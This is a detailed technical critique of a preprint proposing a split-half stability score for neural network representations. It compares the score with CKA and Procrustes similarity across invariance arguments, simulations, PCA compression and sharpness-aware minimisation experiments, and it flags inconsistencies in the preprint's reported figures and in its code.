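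| Multiply each input's row by its own positive number | None | Can fall |
| Add a constant to a feature | Can change | 1 |
| Rotate the features | Can change | 1 |
| Copy every feature the same number of times | Can change | 1 |
| Multiply individual features by different numbers | Can change | Can fall |

Scaling both patterns by α multiplies both their inner product and the product of their lengths by α², so the cosine is unchanged in every half. Reordering the features leaves the exact average unchanged because every division of the reordered features corresponds to a division of the original ones, and all divisions are equally likely. However, a program that draws thirty divisions from a fixed seed will draw different ones after the reordering, so its estimate can change slightly.

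Constants affect S because cosine distance measures angles from the origin. If a feature's activity is 50 for every photograph, adding that feature pulls all the patterns towards the same direction, even though it doesn't help tell the photographs apart. CKA removes such constants by centring, but the definition of S leaves them in. Raju's preprocessing tests confirm that centring can change the score. Two published values of S are comparable only if both researchers centred their features or neither did, and if they treated rescaling the same way.

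Rescaling individual features can change S, even though it moves no information between them. For example, multiplying feature 1 by −0.2 and feature 3 by 1.4 produces the same table as the rotation above, with columns −0.4u, v, 2.8u and v. S falls from 1/2 to 1/6 because light now outweighs the object in one half.

### Copied features and the length of a test

The original table is the two-column table (2u, v) written out twice. With one copy S is −1/2, and with two copies it is 1/2. Further copies continue the rise:

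| Copies of (2u, v) | Features | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.96 |

The eight features carry no more information about a photograph than two would, because the rest are copies. With enough copies, any random half contains each feature about equally often, so both RDMs approach the RDM of the whole and S approaches 1. Duplicating the same columns several times can therefore produce a high score. In a real system, the redundancy might be useful, since it would protect the geometry against the loss of units, or it might be waste. Raju lists this as an open question.

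Examiners have known a version of this effect for over a century. A long test is more reliable than a short one made of similar questions, because accidental errors partly cancel. When an examiner correlates two halves of a test, each is only half as long as the real one, and the correlation understates how reliable the whole is. The usual correction is the Spearman–Brown formula. If r is the correlation between the halves, the reliability of the whole test is

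2r / (1 + r).

A correlation of 0.6 between halves becomes 0.75.

The formula follows from a simple model. Suppose a pupil's score on each half is a true ability, with variance t, plus an error, with variance e. The halves share the ability but have independent errors, so they correlate at r = t/(t + e). Adding the halves doubles the ability, which multiplies its variance by 4, while the error variances add to 2e. Two complete tests of this kind would correlate at 4t/(4t + 2e), which simplifies to 2r/(1 + r). For a test k times as long as each half, the same steps give kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

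These steps assume that both halves measure the same ability equally well, that their error variances are equal, and that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the ability. These assumptions are reasonable when the things being divided are interchangeable. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) provide a typical use in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*. They altered images so that one family of models still predicted the same brain responses, and measured how far the predictions of other families changed. They then computed the resulting pattern over pairs of families from separate halves of the target images to see whether it was consistent. The corrected reliability averaged 0.977, corresponding to a correlation of roughly 0.955 between halves. The target images are largely interchangeable for this purpose, and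 a study could plausibly use twice as many.

The definition of S includes no such correction for features, and if one were added, it would be unclear what the corrected value measured. For recorded neurons, it could estimate how well all the recorded neurons would agree with a second group of the same size. A network layer is not a sample of anything larger, so there is no second group to compare it with.

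The model behind the formula can also fail outright. For the two-column table, where r = −1/2, the formula gives −2, which is impossible for a correlation. Starting from S = 0.5 with four features, it predicts 0.67 for eight, but copying the features gives 0.96. Copied features add no new errors, and the halves of the smaller table disagree because one contains the object and the other the light, not because of error. Cosine distances also don't fit the model, because they don't add up over features the way scores on two half-tests add up to the score on the whole test. Squared Euclidean distances do add up this way. S also replaces the cosine distances with ranks.

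Still, length has the same general effect here, which makes representations of different widths hard to compare. For example, two models could have features of equal quality, each a mixture of shared structure and independent noise, but one has 768 features and the other 2,048. If halves of the first correlate at 0.6, the formula predicts 0.8 for halves of the second, so the wider model would look more stable only because it has more features.

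Something like this may have happened in the first version of Raju's preprint, which gives scores for three vision transformers that differ mainly in size. On one image collection, the tiny model (192 features) scored 0.421, the small one (384) scored 0.536 and the base model (768) scored 0.644. Raju suggests that stability in transformers grows with capacity. Starting from the tiny model's score, the formula predicts 0.59 and 0.74 for the other two from width alone, a larger rise than the one observed. Width could therefore account for the whole trend, although three models are too few to be sure. Width clearly isn't the only influence, because in the same list ResNet-18, with 512 features, scored 0.680, and ResNet-50, with 2,048, scored 0.652.

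A researcher could remove differences in feature count by drawing the same number of features at random from every model before computing S. S then measures how well a fixed number of features recovers the geometry, which is often what someone planning to record or keep 200 units wants to know. It doesn't measure how redundant each complete layer is.

### The objection that the coordinates are arbitrary

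S depends on the native basis, so one could object that it measures an arbitrary choice of coordinates. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) gives the general argument. Let h be the vector of activities in a layer, and suppose the next step of the network multiplies it by a weight matrix W. If we replace h by Dh and W by WD⁻¹, where D is any invertible matrix, the product is still (WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh, so the network's outputs don't change for any input. The representation is therefore defined only up to an invertible linear map, a kind of freedom that physicists call gauge freedom.

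Cain tested what such maps do to the geometry of two small trained networks. In one that recognises handwritten digits, a map that left every prediction unchanged shifted the cosine similarity between two inputs by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the map. The number of neighbours shared by the two sets, divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both, was 0.72, so between eight and nine of the ten typically remained. In an image classifier, a map that stretched some directions twenty times as much as others gave over a third of the images a different nearest neighbour. Pure rotations left all the cosines unchanged, as rotations always do.

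The objection to S also applies to cosine distances, RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance. All of them change under a general invertible map, although the last two don't change under rotations. Anyone who rejects S because an invertible map can change it should reject these measures too, and keep only measures such as canonical correlation analysis, which no invertible map changes. Cain recommends either using measures of this kind or fixing the coordinates by a convention. The suggested convention is whitening, which rescales the representation so that it has equal variance in every direction.

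If two researchers start from h and Dh and both whiten, their results can differ only by a rotation. Rotation preserves angles, so they get the same cosine distances and therefore the same complete RDM. But S can change under rotation, so they could still get different values of S.

Raju concedes that S is not an intrinsic property of the geometry, but replies that it is meant for work in which the native coordinates themselves matter. Engineers prune a network by deleting particular units, and researchers run ablations by switching off particular units to see what fails. A linear probe restricted to 100 units can use only those 100 values, not the rotated combinations that would have worked better. For these purposes, it doesn't matter whether the network has these coordinates for a good reason, because they are the ones the researcher removes or selects.

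This reply supports using S to predict what happens when units are removed or selected, but not ranking two models by their inherent stability if their coordinates play different roles. Of the uses Raju names, the current version of the preprint tests only the subset probes. Only arguments support using S for pruning and for dropout, which switches off random units during training.

### Evidence that some coordinates are preferred

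Whether the coordinates are arbitrary depends on what the network does next. Most layers apply an activation function to each unit separately. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Rotating the activities before this step changes which values become zero, and in general the later weights can't be adjusted to compensate. They can, however, compensate for reordering the units or multiplying a unit by a positive number. So with ReLU, the choice of axes isn't arbitrary but the scale of each axis is, whereas S depends on both, as the rescaled table showed.

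In parts of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, nothing fixes the choice of axes. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) describes two rotational symmetries in the attention mechanism and breaks them by adding random biases during training. The residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, has a similar symmetry. All the reading and writing is linear, so rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to match would give the same model.

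Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that trained models nevertheless favour some of these coordinates. In a model with 200 million parameters, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that sometimes took extremely large values. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common. If the basis were arbitrary, each feature would be spread over many coordinates and the kurtosis should be about 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activities.

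They then looked for the cause. Removing the small basis dependence in the model's normalisation step made no difference. Rotating a trained model barely changed its performance, which ruled out rounding errors in its ordinary operation as the cause. They also trained models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream. These models learned as well as the original even though the kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3, so the original model didn't need its preferred coordinates.

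Adam, the optimiser that had trained the model, was the likely remaining cause because it adjusts its step size separately for each weight. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports a follow-up in which replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent removed the effect in a 12-million-parameter model. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the mechanism in a much simpler problem, reconstructing a matrix from partial measurements. With the same data and starting point, rotating the internal coordinates changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but did not change gradient descent's. Reordering the coordinates or reversing their signs did not affect Adam's solution, and these changes also leave S unchanged. Across twelve problems, no basis gave Adam a consistently better reconstruction.

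*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trained transformers less well after a random rotation of all their parameters together, while rotations confined to single layers did less harm. Elhage and colleagues inserted rotations of a milder kind, so the two results are compatible. This complicates the interpretation of S, since two language models could perform equally well but differ in the stability of their residual streams because of how the optimiser treated the coordinates.

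*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tests whether networks trained from different starting points arrive at similar individual units, or only at the same geometry with arbitrarily rotated axes. It matched units one by one, gradually rotated one network to see whether the match got worse, and found that the axes of different networks agree more than expected by chance. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reaches a more mixed conclusion, that the basis matters but no single basis is necessary for the same accuracy.

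In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extend the finding to brains. They report axes that are consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also argue that these axes are useful because they keep fewer neurons active and shorten the wiring to later stages. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the choice of axes affects performance. They trained 180 image classifiers, pushing half towards the axes of a reference network and half away from them. At every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate. However, the measure used to push the networks responds to the geometry of the whole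 population as well as to single units, so some of the difference in accuracy may have come from distorting the geometry.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers a proof of why axes might converge. Suppose a linear map (plus a constant if needed) turns one network's activities into another's at two adjacent layers with a ReLU between them. Each unit that crosses zero leaves a kink in the next layer's response, and an invertible linear map can move a kink but can't remove it. The kinks in the two networks must therefore line up, which forces the units to match one to one, apart from their order and scale. The theorem covers only the units the task uses. It gives complete agreement when the task is hard enough to require all of them, but networks in use often have spare units. Because the match doesn't fix the scale of each ReLU unit, even two perfectly matched networks could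 have different values of S.

These results don't imply that S should be high. A preferred basis may be one in which each unit has a separate function, and *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes an emerging consensus, after conflicting studies, that networks tend at least somewhat toward such a basis. In the cat and truck example, the coordinates with one feature for the object and one for the light are the easiest to interpret but have the lowest S of the four tables.

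The control that Elhage and colleagues applied to kurtosis would also help here. Averaging S over many random rotations of the same matrix gives a baseline that depends only on the Gram matrix and the number of features. If the native score lies well above or below this baseline, the native axes are responsible for the difference. Because the baseline is computed at the same width, width alone does not raise a model's score relative to it.

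## Simulations with known structure

The four photographs prove that S and CKA can diverge, but they can't show which features of ordinary data change each score, or by how much. In a simulation, the researcher builds the representation from parts, and so knows its true structure and can change one part at a time. Raju ran several such simulations. Because he chose the parts, simple arithmetic predicts many of the results, so readers can check both his numbers and the conclusions he drew from them.

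### Adding noise to a signal

The first simulation mixes a signal with noise in a table of 200 inputs and 256 features. To make the signal, Raju gave each input 50 random hidden values and made every feature a random weighted sum of them. The noise is a separate random number in every cell. A mixing level α runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (pure signal) in 21 steps. S rose with α, with a rank correlation of 0.997. The January version reports that figure in its main text but 0.987 in its appendix, for what appears to be the same test.

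The recipe printed in the preprint can't have produced these results. It is

X = α ZW/‖ZW‖ + (1 − α)ε,

where Z holds the hidden values, W the weights and ε the noise. Dividing ZW by its norm leaves a typical cell of the signal at about 0.004, because a total squared size of 1 has to cover 51,200 cells. A typical cell of the noise is about 1. At α = 0.9, the noise would still be 25 times as large as the signal, and S would be close to 0 at every level except α = 1. Raju reports an S of 0.701 at α = 0.9. If signal and noise have the same typical size before mixing, the expected value is 0.70, so the error is probably in the printed formula and not in the experiment. The module of Shesha that calculates S has no code for the sweep that could settle the matter.

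Even a perfectly clean signal would score only about 0.70 here. The cosine between two inputs' hidden values varies from pair to pair, with a variance of about 1/50. Each half of the table estimates that cosine from 128 random mixtures, which adds an error with a variance of about 1/128. The halves share the first kind of variation but not the second, so their correlation is

(1/50) / (1/50 + 1/128) = 0.72,

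or about 0.70 after converting to ranks. With 768 features instead of 256, the same clean signal would score about 0.88. The January version describes the sweep as recovering the ground truth with near-perfect accuracy, but that is true only of the order of the mixing levels. The value of S also depends on how many features there are for each dimension that the signal fills.

S also detects noise most easily when the noise is independent in every cell. If a disturbance moved many features together, as a change in alertness can across a population of neurons, both halves would contain it and S would not distinguish it from structure.

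The January version also used simulated data to test which changes leave S unchanged, and it reported that rotating the features changed the score by less than 0.003. The current version proves that rotation can change S a great deal. The simulated scores probably changed so little because the features were already random mixtures, and rotating them produces more random mixtures with the same statistics. If some features had had distinct roles, as in the cat and truck table, the test would have shown that S depends on rotation.

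### Pairs with every combination of scores

Raju next built pairs of representations to cover all four combinations of high and low scores, with 15 pairs for each. He used debiased CKA. The averages were as follows:

| Pair | CKA between the two | S |
|---|---|---|
| A strong signal and a slightly noisier copy | 0.998 | 0.701 |
| Two unrelated strong signals | 0.001 | 0.701 |
| Two unrelated tables of mostly noise | −0.001 | 0.001 |
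| Pure noise and a slightly noisier copy | 0.978 | −0.001 |

The last row shows high similarity with low stability. X is a table of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and Y is X plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. The expected CKA is 1/(1 + 0.15²), or 0.978, because Y is nearly the same as X. S is zero because the features are independent, so the distances in one half are unrelated to those in the other. Raju calls this case adversarial. He planned to discard any pair that missed the target scores, but all 15 pairs he drew met them.

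This pair proves that a high CKA between two tables doesn't imply a high S for either. Such examples are easy to find because CKA compares two tables while S describes one. Every table has a CKA of 1 with itself, so any table with a low S is an example, and random noise is the easiest to make. The pair therefore doesn't show that two trained networks could share a meaningful geometry and still fail to reproduce it from half their features. The rotated versions of the cat and truck table are better evidence that this is possible, because they share a meaningful geometry.

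The January appendix also reports a rank correlation of 0.204 between S and CKA over all 60 pairs, as evidence that the two measure largely different things. Raju took equal numbers from the four groups because sampling mixing levels at random would itself have created a correlation. But this design also largely determines the correlation, which would be close to zero if the two groups with high CKA did not differ slightly. Their values are 0.998 and 0.978, and the group with the higher value is also the stable one. If the order within groups is otherwise random, that difference alone gives an expected correlation of 0.19.

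### Deleting the strongest components

The January version's explanation of how stability differs from similarity relied mostly on a third simulation. Raju built a table of 200 inputs and 256 features from principal components pointing in random directions, with a singular value of 100/i for component i (100, 50, 33.3 and so on). A component's variance is proportional to the square of its singular value, so the first has four times the variance of the second. He then deleted the strongest k components and calculated S for the remaining table and CKA between it and the original.

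The CKA values follow from the choice of singular values. The numerator of CKA adds up products of matching variances, so only components that survive in both tables contribute, each in proportion to i⁻⁴. After dividing by the two norms,

CKA = √(sum of i⁻⁴ over i > k / sum of i⁻⁴ over all i).

For k = 1, this is √(0.082/1.082), or 0.276, and for k = 2 it is 0.135. Raju reports 0.273 and 0.136. So CKA falls steeply because the spectrum is steep. If all 200 components had equal variance, deleting one would lower CKA only to 0.997.

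S hardly moved at first, falling from 0.981 to 0.955 when the first component went. The January version, which gives 0.979 and 0.950 for the same two points, follows S through many more deletions:

| Components deleted | Share of variance left | CKA, from the formula | S, January version | Dimensions effectively filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.390 | 0.276 | 0.950 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 0.135 | 0.922 | 8 |
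| 5 | 0.108 | 0.043 | 0.846 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.016 | 0.715 | 28 |
| 30 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 0.299 | 66 |

The last column is the participation ratio, calculated from the same singular values. It is 2.5 for the complete table. Because the components point in random directions, each one is spread over all 256 features, and both halves of the features contain part of every component. Deleting the first component leaves a geometry that fills about five dimensions, which 128 features can still capture well. Deleting more components spreads the remaining variance over more dimensions, so the two halves estimate the distances less accurately and S declines.

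A deletion can even raise S. In the cat and truck table, the first principal component corresponds to the object. Deleting it leaves features 1 and 3 blank and features 2 and 4 responding to the light. In two of the three ways to divide the features into halves, the halves now agree perfectly. The third puts both blank features in one half, which leaves no distances to rank there, so Shesha skips it. S rises from 1/2 to 1, while CKA with the original drops to 0.24.

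### A discrepancy in the Procrustes scores

Raju also reports a Procrustes similarity for each deletion, which is 0.389 after the first. The preprint defines this similarity as

1 − ‖X − YR‖² / (‖X‖² + ‖Y‖²),

after scaling both tables to a norm of 1, with R as the best rotation. That is the same as normalised Bures similarity. When Y is X with some components missing, it equals the square root of the share of variance left, so the first deletion should give √0.390, or 0.62. The reported 0.389 matches the share of variance itself, and so do the values for later deletions:

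| Components deleted | Printed formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.389 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.238 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.108 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.055 |

One common form of Procrustes analysis stretches or shrinks one of the tables as well as rotating it. Subtracting the remaining mismatch from one then gives the square of the Bures similarity, which would explain the reported numbers. The choice of formula affects the January claim that every similarity measure fell below 0.4 as soon as the first component was deleted. By the printed formula, Procrustes similarity doesn't fall below 0.4 until the fourth deletion, though it still falls much faster than S.

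The Procrustes function in Shesha gives a third result because it averages the squared mismatch over all the cells of the table instead of adding it up. With its default scaling, it can't return less than 0.99998 for tables of this size, however different they are. The package's debiased CKA also wrongly leaves the diagonal entries in its largest term, so two unrelated random tables of 200 by 256 would score around 0.56 instead of 0. Raju reports −0.006 for two such tables, so the experiments must have used other code. Anyone using the package to repeat these comparisons should test both functions on random data first.

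Mismatches like these are common in the field. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) describe how differences in naming and implementation make studies hard to compare, and count at least 12 variations of CKA alone.

### Two readings of the same result

In the January version, Raju interpreted the deletion experiment as showing a weakness of CKA, arguing that similarity measures collapse once the top components are deleted because they depend on the dominant variance, while S remains sensitive to fine structure spread over the weaker components. The same version reports that S kept 110 times as much signal as CKA after 30 deletions.

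That comparison treats the two scores as if they were on one scale. CKA measures how similar the reduced table is to the original, so it should be low for a table that has lost 61% of its variance. S is computed without reference to the original, so a ratio between the two scores has no clear meaning. One could equally reverse the January reading and criticize S for barely changing when the most important component was deleted. For a fairer comparison, a researcher could correlate the complete RDM before a deletion with the complete RDM after it. That correlation should also drop sharply, since the first component largely determines the original distances.

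The current version of the preprint drops the January interpretation. It says that the two statistics measure different properties, and it attributes the small initial change in S to the random orientation of the components. If each component had occupied its own feature, the CKA values would be the same, but S would start near zero, because one half of the features would contain the first component and the other half would not.

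Another of Raju's simulations tests the January reading more directly. He added random noise only to the weaker components, leaving unchanged the leading ones that together explain 90% of the variance. If S were sensitive to fine structure that CKA misses, it should fall before CKA, but it didn't. Small amounts of noise left CKA above 0.999 and S near its starting value of 0.971, and larger amounts changed both. This is expected, since strong components dominate both measures.

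### Whitening

Raju repeated the deletions after different kinds of preprocessing, including whitening, which evens out the variance across directions. After 30 deletions, debiased CKA was near zero or negative in every case, and S was between 0.28 and 0.42. The contrast therefore doesn't depend on whether a researcher centres or rescales the data first. Raju claimed in the main text of the January version that whitening made CKA recover, but the appendix shows it rising only from −0.076 to −0.054.

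Whitening had a larger effect on S before any deletion, lowering it from 0.98 to 0.50. Whitening gives weak components more weight, so the geometry fills more dimensions and a half of the features captures it less well. Raju suggests that whitening amplifies noise, which may well happen in real recordings, but this table contains no separate noise, only strong and weak components made in the same way.

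The value of 0.50 also depends on the degree of whitening. Raju used a setting that only partly evens out the variances. Complete whitening of a table with 200 inputs and 256 features would put every pair of inputs at the same distance, leaving no geometry to recover. The inner products from the two halves would then add up to the same constant for every pair, so any pair that looked close in one half would look far apart in the other, and S would approach −1.

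## Experiments that transform or retrain networks

Two further experiments start from representations that Raju didn't build himself, unlike the data in his simulations. In the larger one, he took the outputs of trained networks and several biological datasets and altered them in known ways. In the other, he trained one small network many times while changing a single setting of the training method.

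### The 79 starting points and their 2,463 versions

The larger experiment covers seven domains:

| Domain | Inputs | Source of the features | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 500 sentences from film reviews | Four sentence encoders | 127 |
| Vision | 400 small photographs | Four image models | 129 |
| Audio | 200 one-second clips of speech | Two speech models | 64 |
| Video | 100 clips of human actions | Two video models and two image models | 128 |
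| Proteins | 200 human protein sequences | Counts and chemical profiles of amino acids | 402 |
| Molecular | 1,000 blood cells | Gene activity, processed in several ways | 767 |
| Neuroscience | Trials from 26 recording sessions | Spike counts of neurons in mice | 846 |

A configuration is one version of a representation, either untouched or altered. The 2,463 configurations come from 79 untouched representations, only 14 of which are outputs of trained networks. Versions of these 14 make up 18% of the configurations. Proteins and blood cells account for nearly half, and some of their features are not learned. For example, one protein encoding is the share of each of the 20 amino acids in the sequence.

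Raju altered the representations in six ways:

- PCA-coordinate compression replaces the features with the scores on the first k principal components, with k between 5 and 300.
- Random projection replaces them with 16 to 256 random mixtures of all the features.
- Noise injection adds random numbers to every cell, at up to the same spread as the data.
- Top-variance selection keeps the 50 to 800 features that vary most.
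- Random selection keeps 50, 100 or 200 features drawn by chance.
- Normalisation either gives every feature a mean of zero and a variance of one (z-scoring) or gives every input's row a length of one.

He calculated S for each version and measured its similarity by averaging its CKA with three references: the unmodified representation, that representation's projection onto 100 principal components (or the nearest number available), and its z-scored copy. He averaged the values so that no single reference would determine the result.

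Because of this choice, an untouched representation doesn't score 1. In vision it scores 0.972. One of the three comparisons is between the representation and itself, which gives 1, so the other two must average 0.958.

A more important consequence is that every reference is a version of the representation under test. The experiment never compares two separately trained networks, although most researchers use CKA to do that. Its similarity score measures how much of one geometry remains after an alteration. For the 79 untouched representations, the score varies only with how much z-scoring them or reducing them to 100 components would change them.

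### The pooled correlation

In the January version of his preprint, Raju pooled all the configurations, found a correlation of about zero between S and CKA, and took it as proof that the two are independent. The current version still lists the figure in an appendix (−0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.03) but declines to interpret it. A breakdown by type of alteration explains the change of mind:

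| Alteration | Configurations | Correlation between S and CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection of features | 201 | 0.92 |
| Random projection | 395 | 0.89 |
| Top-variance selection | 287 | 0.62 |
| Noise injection | 395 | 0.58 |
| Normalisation | 158 | 0.34 |
| None | 79 | 0.31 |
| PCA-coordinate compression | 948 | −0.47 |

Raju sorts these into three regimes. The first four rows form one, with a correlation of +0.75 (1,278 configurations). Normalised and untouched representations, which he calls natural encoders, form the second, at +0.33 (237 configurations, two-thirds of them normalised copies). PCA is the third, at −0.47.

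None of the seven correlations is near zero, so the pooled correlation doesn't describe any group in the study. It is near zero because positive and negative relationships happened to cancel, and how far they cancel depends on how many configurations of each kind the researcher included. Raju used twelve PCA settings for each representation and five random projections. With only three PCA settings, PCA would have supplied about 14% of the configurations instead of 38%, and the pooled correlation would almost certainly have been positive.

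The pooled correlation is lower than the average of the three group correlations, which is 0.24 when weighted by group size. The remaining gap must come from differences between the groups, probably because PCA versions tend to have a low S and a high CKA, which lowers the pooled correlation.

Raju checked the pooled correlation by leaving out parts of the data. It was −0.09 without the neuroscience recordings, 0.04 without the proteins, and −0.05 with only the four machine-learning domains. Each check removed whole domains and kept the PCA versions of the rest, so none could have exposed the problem. Leaving out one type of alteration at a time would have exposed it.

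The same difficulty affects the correlations for single domains, which also mix the alterations. They range from −0.36 for proteins to 0.06 for the molecular data. The value for the mouse recordings, 0.01, could result from the same cancellation as the near-zero overall value. An earlier version of the preprint emphasized the mouse result and argued that stability and similarity do not reliably vary together in learned representations generally, whether evolution or gradient descent produced them.

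The correlation between similarity and S also depends on how similarity is measured. Across the 127 language configurations, S had a weak negative correlation (−0.22) with a variant of CKA that first discards the weakest components, and a weak positive correlation (+0.28) with Procrustes similarity.

### What the group correlations measure

The correlations within groups are more informative than the pooled one, but they also depend on the experiment's design. For random selection, the correlation is 0.92. A version with 50 features reproduces the original distances less well than one with 200, which lowers CKA. Each half of the 50-feature version also has only 25 features, which lowers S. The number of features therefore moves both scores in the same direction, which produces a strong correlation even if the scores are otherwise barely related. If Raju had compared only versions with exactly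 200 features, the correlation could have been much weaker.

The current version of the preprint calls the first four alterations "non-PCA". An earlier version called them "geometry-preserving" and said that S and CKA are redundant under them. It cited the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection onto enough dimensions approximately preserves all the distances. But if the distances were preserved perfectly, CKA with the untouched representation would always be 1 and couldn't correlate with S. The correlation exists because projections onto fewer dimensions preserve the distances less well. Adding noise as large as the data doesn't preserve the geometry either.

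Across the 79 unaltered representations, S and CKA have a correlation of 0.31 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.55). This is the most direct evidence on whether the two are related without any intervention, but the interval is wide and the similarity score is the unusual one described above.

The intervals for the larger groups are narrower than they should be. Raju calculated them by resampling configurations, which treats the twelve PCA versions of one sentence encoder, for example, as independent, even though they come from the same representation and will tend to behave alike. Resampling the 79 representations, each with all its versions, would give wider intervals. A correlation of 0.89 would still be positive, but a reader who takes 2,463 as the sample size would overestimate its precision.

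He also fitted a statistical model and found that the identity of the underlying representation accounts for about 10% of the variation in S. An earlier version of the preprint cites this result to rule out distortion from the choice of encoders. The result also implies that most of the variation in S within this collection comes from the alterations made to the representations, so the study is better evidence about those alterations than about the networks.

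### PCA compression of real representations

PCA produced the most striking result. With 300 components, the similarity score for vision returned to its pre-compression value of 0.972, while S fell from 0.732 to −0.136. For language, the similarity score recovered to 0.993 and S fell from 0.761 to −0.098.

S was near zero with 5 components, the fewest tested, and fell below zero as more were kept. The correlation between the number of components and S was negative in all seven domains, including −0.86 in vision, −0.94 in language and −0.88 in audio. If compression had lowered S by discarding information, S should have been lowest with 5 components and recovered as more were kept. CKA did rise with the number of components, as expected when less is lost.

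Raju found the same collapse in a separate test of 15 vision models on two image collections. The models had between 512 and 2,048 features, and reducing these to 64 principal components lowered the average S from 0.620 to −0.112. All 30 results were negative, ranging from −0.204 to −0.055.

The cause is the change of coordinates, which can alter S even when it loses no information, as the cat and truck table showed. In PCA coordinates each component is a single column, so only one half of the columns can contain the strongest component.

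This explains why S drops to about zero, but not why it goes below. It goes below because no two principal-component scores are correlated. If the two halves are A and B, every entry of X_AᵀX_B is therefore zero, so the CKA between the halves is exactly zero, however the columns are divided.

The numerator of CKA must also be zero when calculated from the two Gram matrices. That calculation includes the diagonal, where each product of matching entries is positive or zero, so the off-diagonal products must add up to a negative number to cancel them. The slight disagreement arises because S compares only different inputs and so leaves out the diagonal.

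The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose there are n inputs, all the patterns within each half have the same length, and each half fills P dimensions by the participation ratio. The correlation between the two sets of inner products is then

−P / (n − 1 − P).

For the cat and truck table in PCA coordinates, n is 4 and P is 1, so the formula gives −1/2, the value found earlier. Keeping more components raises P and makes the result more negative, which matches the trend in Raju's data. The formula is only a guide, because real patterns differ in length and S is based on ranks. With 400 images and 32 columns in each half, the formula can't go below −0.09, but the average for the 15 vision models was −0.112.

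PCA coordinates therefore almost automatically give a score around or slightly below zero, so we can learn little from it about the network that produced the data. The correlation of −0.47 arises mostly because using more components raises CKA and lowers S.

Like PCA, random projection reduces the number of columns and abandons the native coordinates, but it discards more of the variance for the same number of columns. Even so, Raju found that S and CKA tend to stay high together under random projection. Each new column mixes all the original columns, so both halves receive part of every strong component.

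A more direct test, which Raju doesn't report, would be to reduce a representation to 64 components and then convert the result back into the original 768 or 2,048 coordinates. The converted table has the same Gram matrix as the 64 columns of scores, and therefore the same CKA with any other representation, but it keeps the native axes. If S returned to about 0.6, the change of coordinates would account for nearly the whole drop. The preprint distinguishes this converted table from the scores and makes no claim about it.

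Researchers often run PCA first to save time or memory. Calculating S after PCA gives a value near zero for almost any network, so Raju uses the native features in his main analyses.

### Retraining with sharpness-aware minimisation

Changing how a network learns is a more realistic intervention than altering a finished representation, since people don't normally use a network after adding noise to its features. Raju changed the learning process using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method from 2021.

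Ordinary training measures how the error changes with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. SAM adds a detour. It first moves the weights a short distance r in the direction that increases the error fastest, measures the slope there, and then applies that slope to the weights where they were before the detour:

w ← w − η∇L(w + r∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖),

where w stands for the weights, L for the error, ∇L for its slope and η for the step size. The aim is to find weights whose neighbours also have a low error, in the hope that such a solution will do better on new data. When r is zero, the detour disappears and the method is ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

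The network was ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, and the data were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Raju used six values of r and 15 random seeds on each collection, which makes 180 trained networks, and kept everything else fixed. He then took the 512 features of the last layer before the output for 2,000 test images. From these he calculated S, and debiased CKA with the SGD baseline. The averages over seeds for CIFAR-10 were:

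| r | Accuracy (%) | CKA with SGD | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SGD) | 94.91 | 1.000 | 0.806 |
| 0.01 | 95.07 | 0.949 | 0.831 |
| 0.02 | 95.29 | 0.946 | 0.851 |
| 0.05 | 95.46 | 0.938 | 0.872 |
| 0.10 | 95.56 | 0.933 | 0.872 |
| 0.20 | 95.50 | 0.925 | 0.851 |

And for CIFAR-100:

| r | Accuracy (%) | CKA with SGD | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SGD) | 76.96 | 1.000 | 0.805 |
| 0.01 | 77.11 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
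| 0.02 | 77.32 | 0.773 | 0.805 |
| 0.05 | 77.48 | 0.777 | 0.806 |
| 0.10 | 77.82 | 0.775 | 0.814 |
| 0.20 | 78.05 | 0.765 | 0.822 |

SAM raised S by 0.067 on CIFAR-10 at r = 0.05, and the increase appeared with all 15 seeds. On CIFAR-100, SAM had no effect on S up to r = 0.05, but the largest radius raised it by 0.018, again with every seed. Both increases are small compared with the range of scores among the 15 vision models mentioned earlier, from about 0.25 to 0.80.

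For this network at least, the training recipe fixes S quite closely, a result the preprint doesn't dwell on. With SGD, the standard deviation of S across seeds was 0.008 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 on CIFAR-100. If training had oriented the geometry arbitrarily relative to the units each time, S could have varied a good deal between runs.

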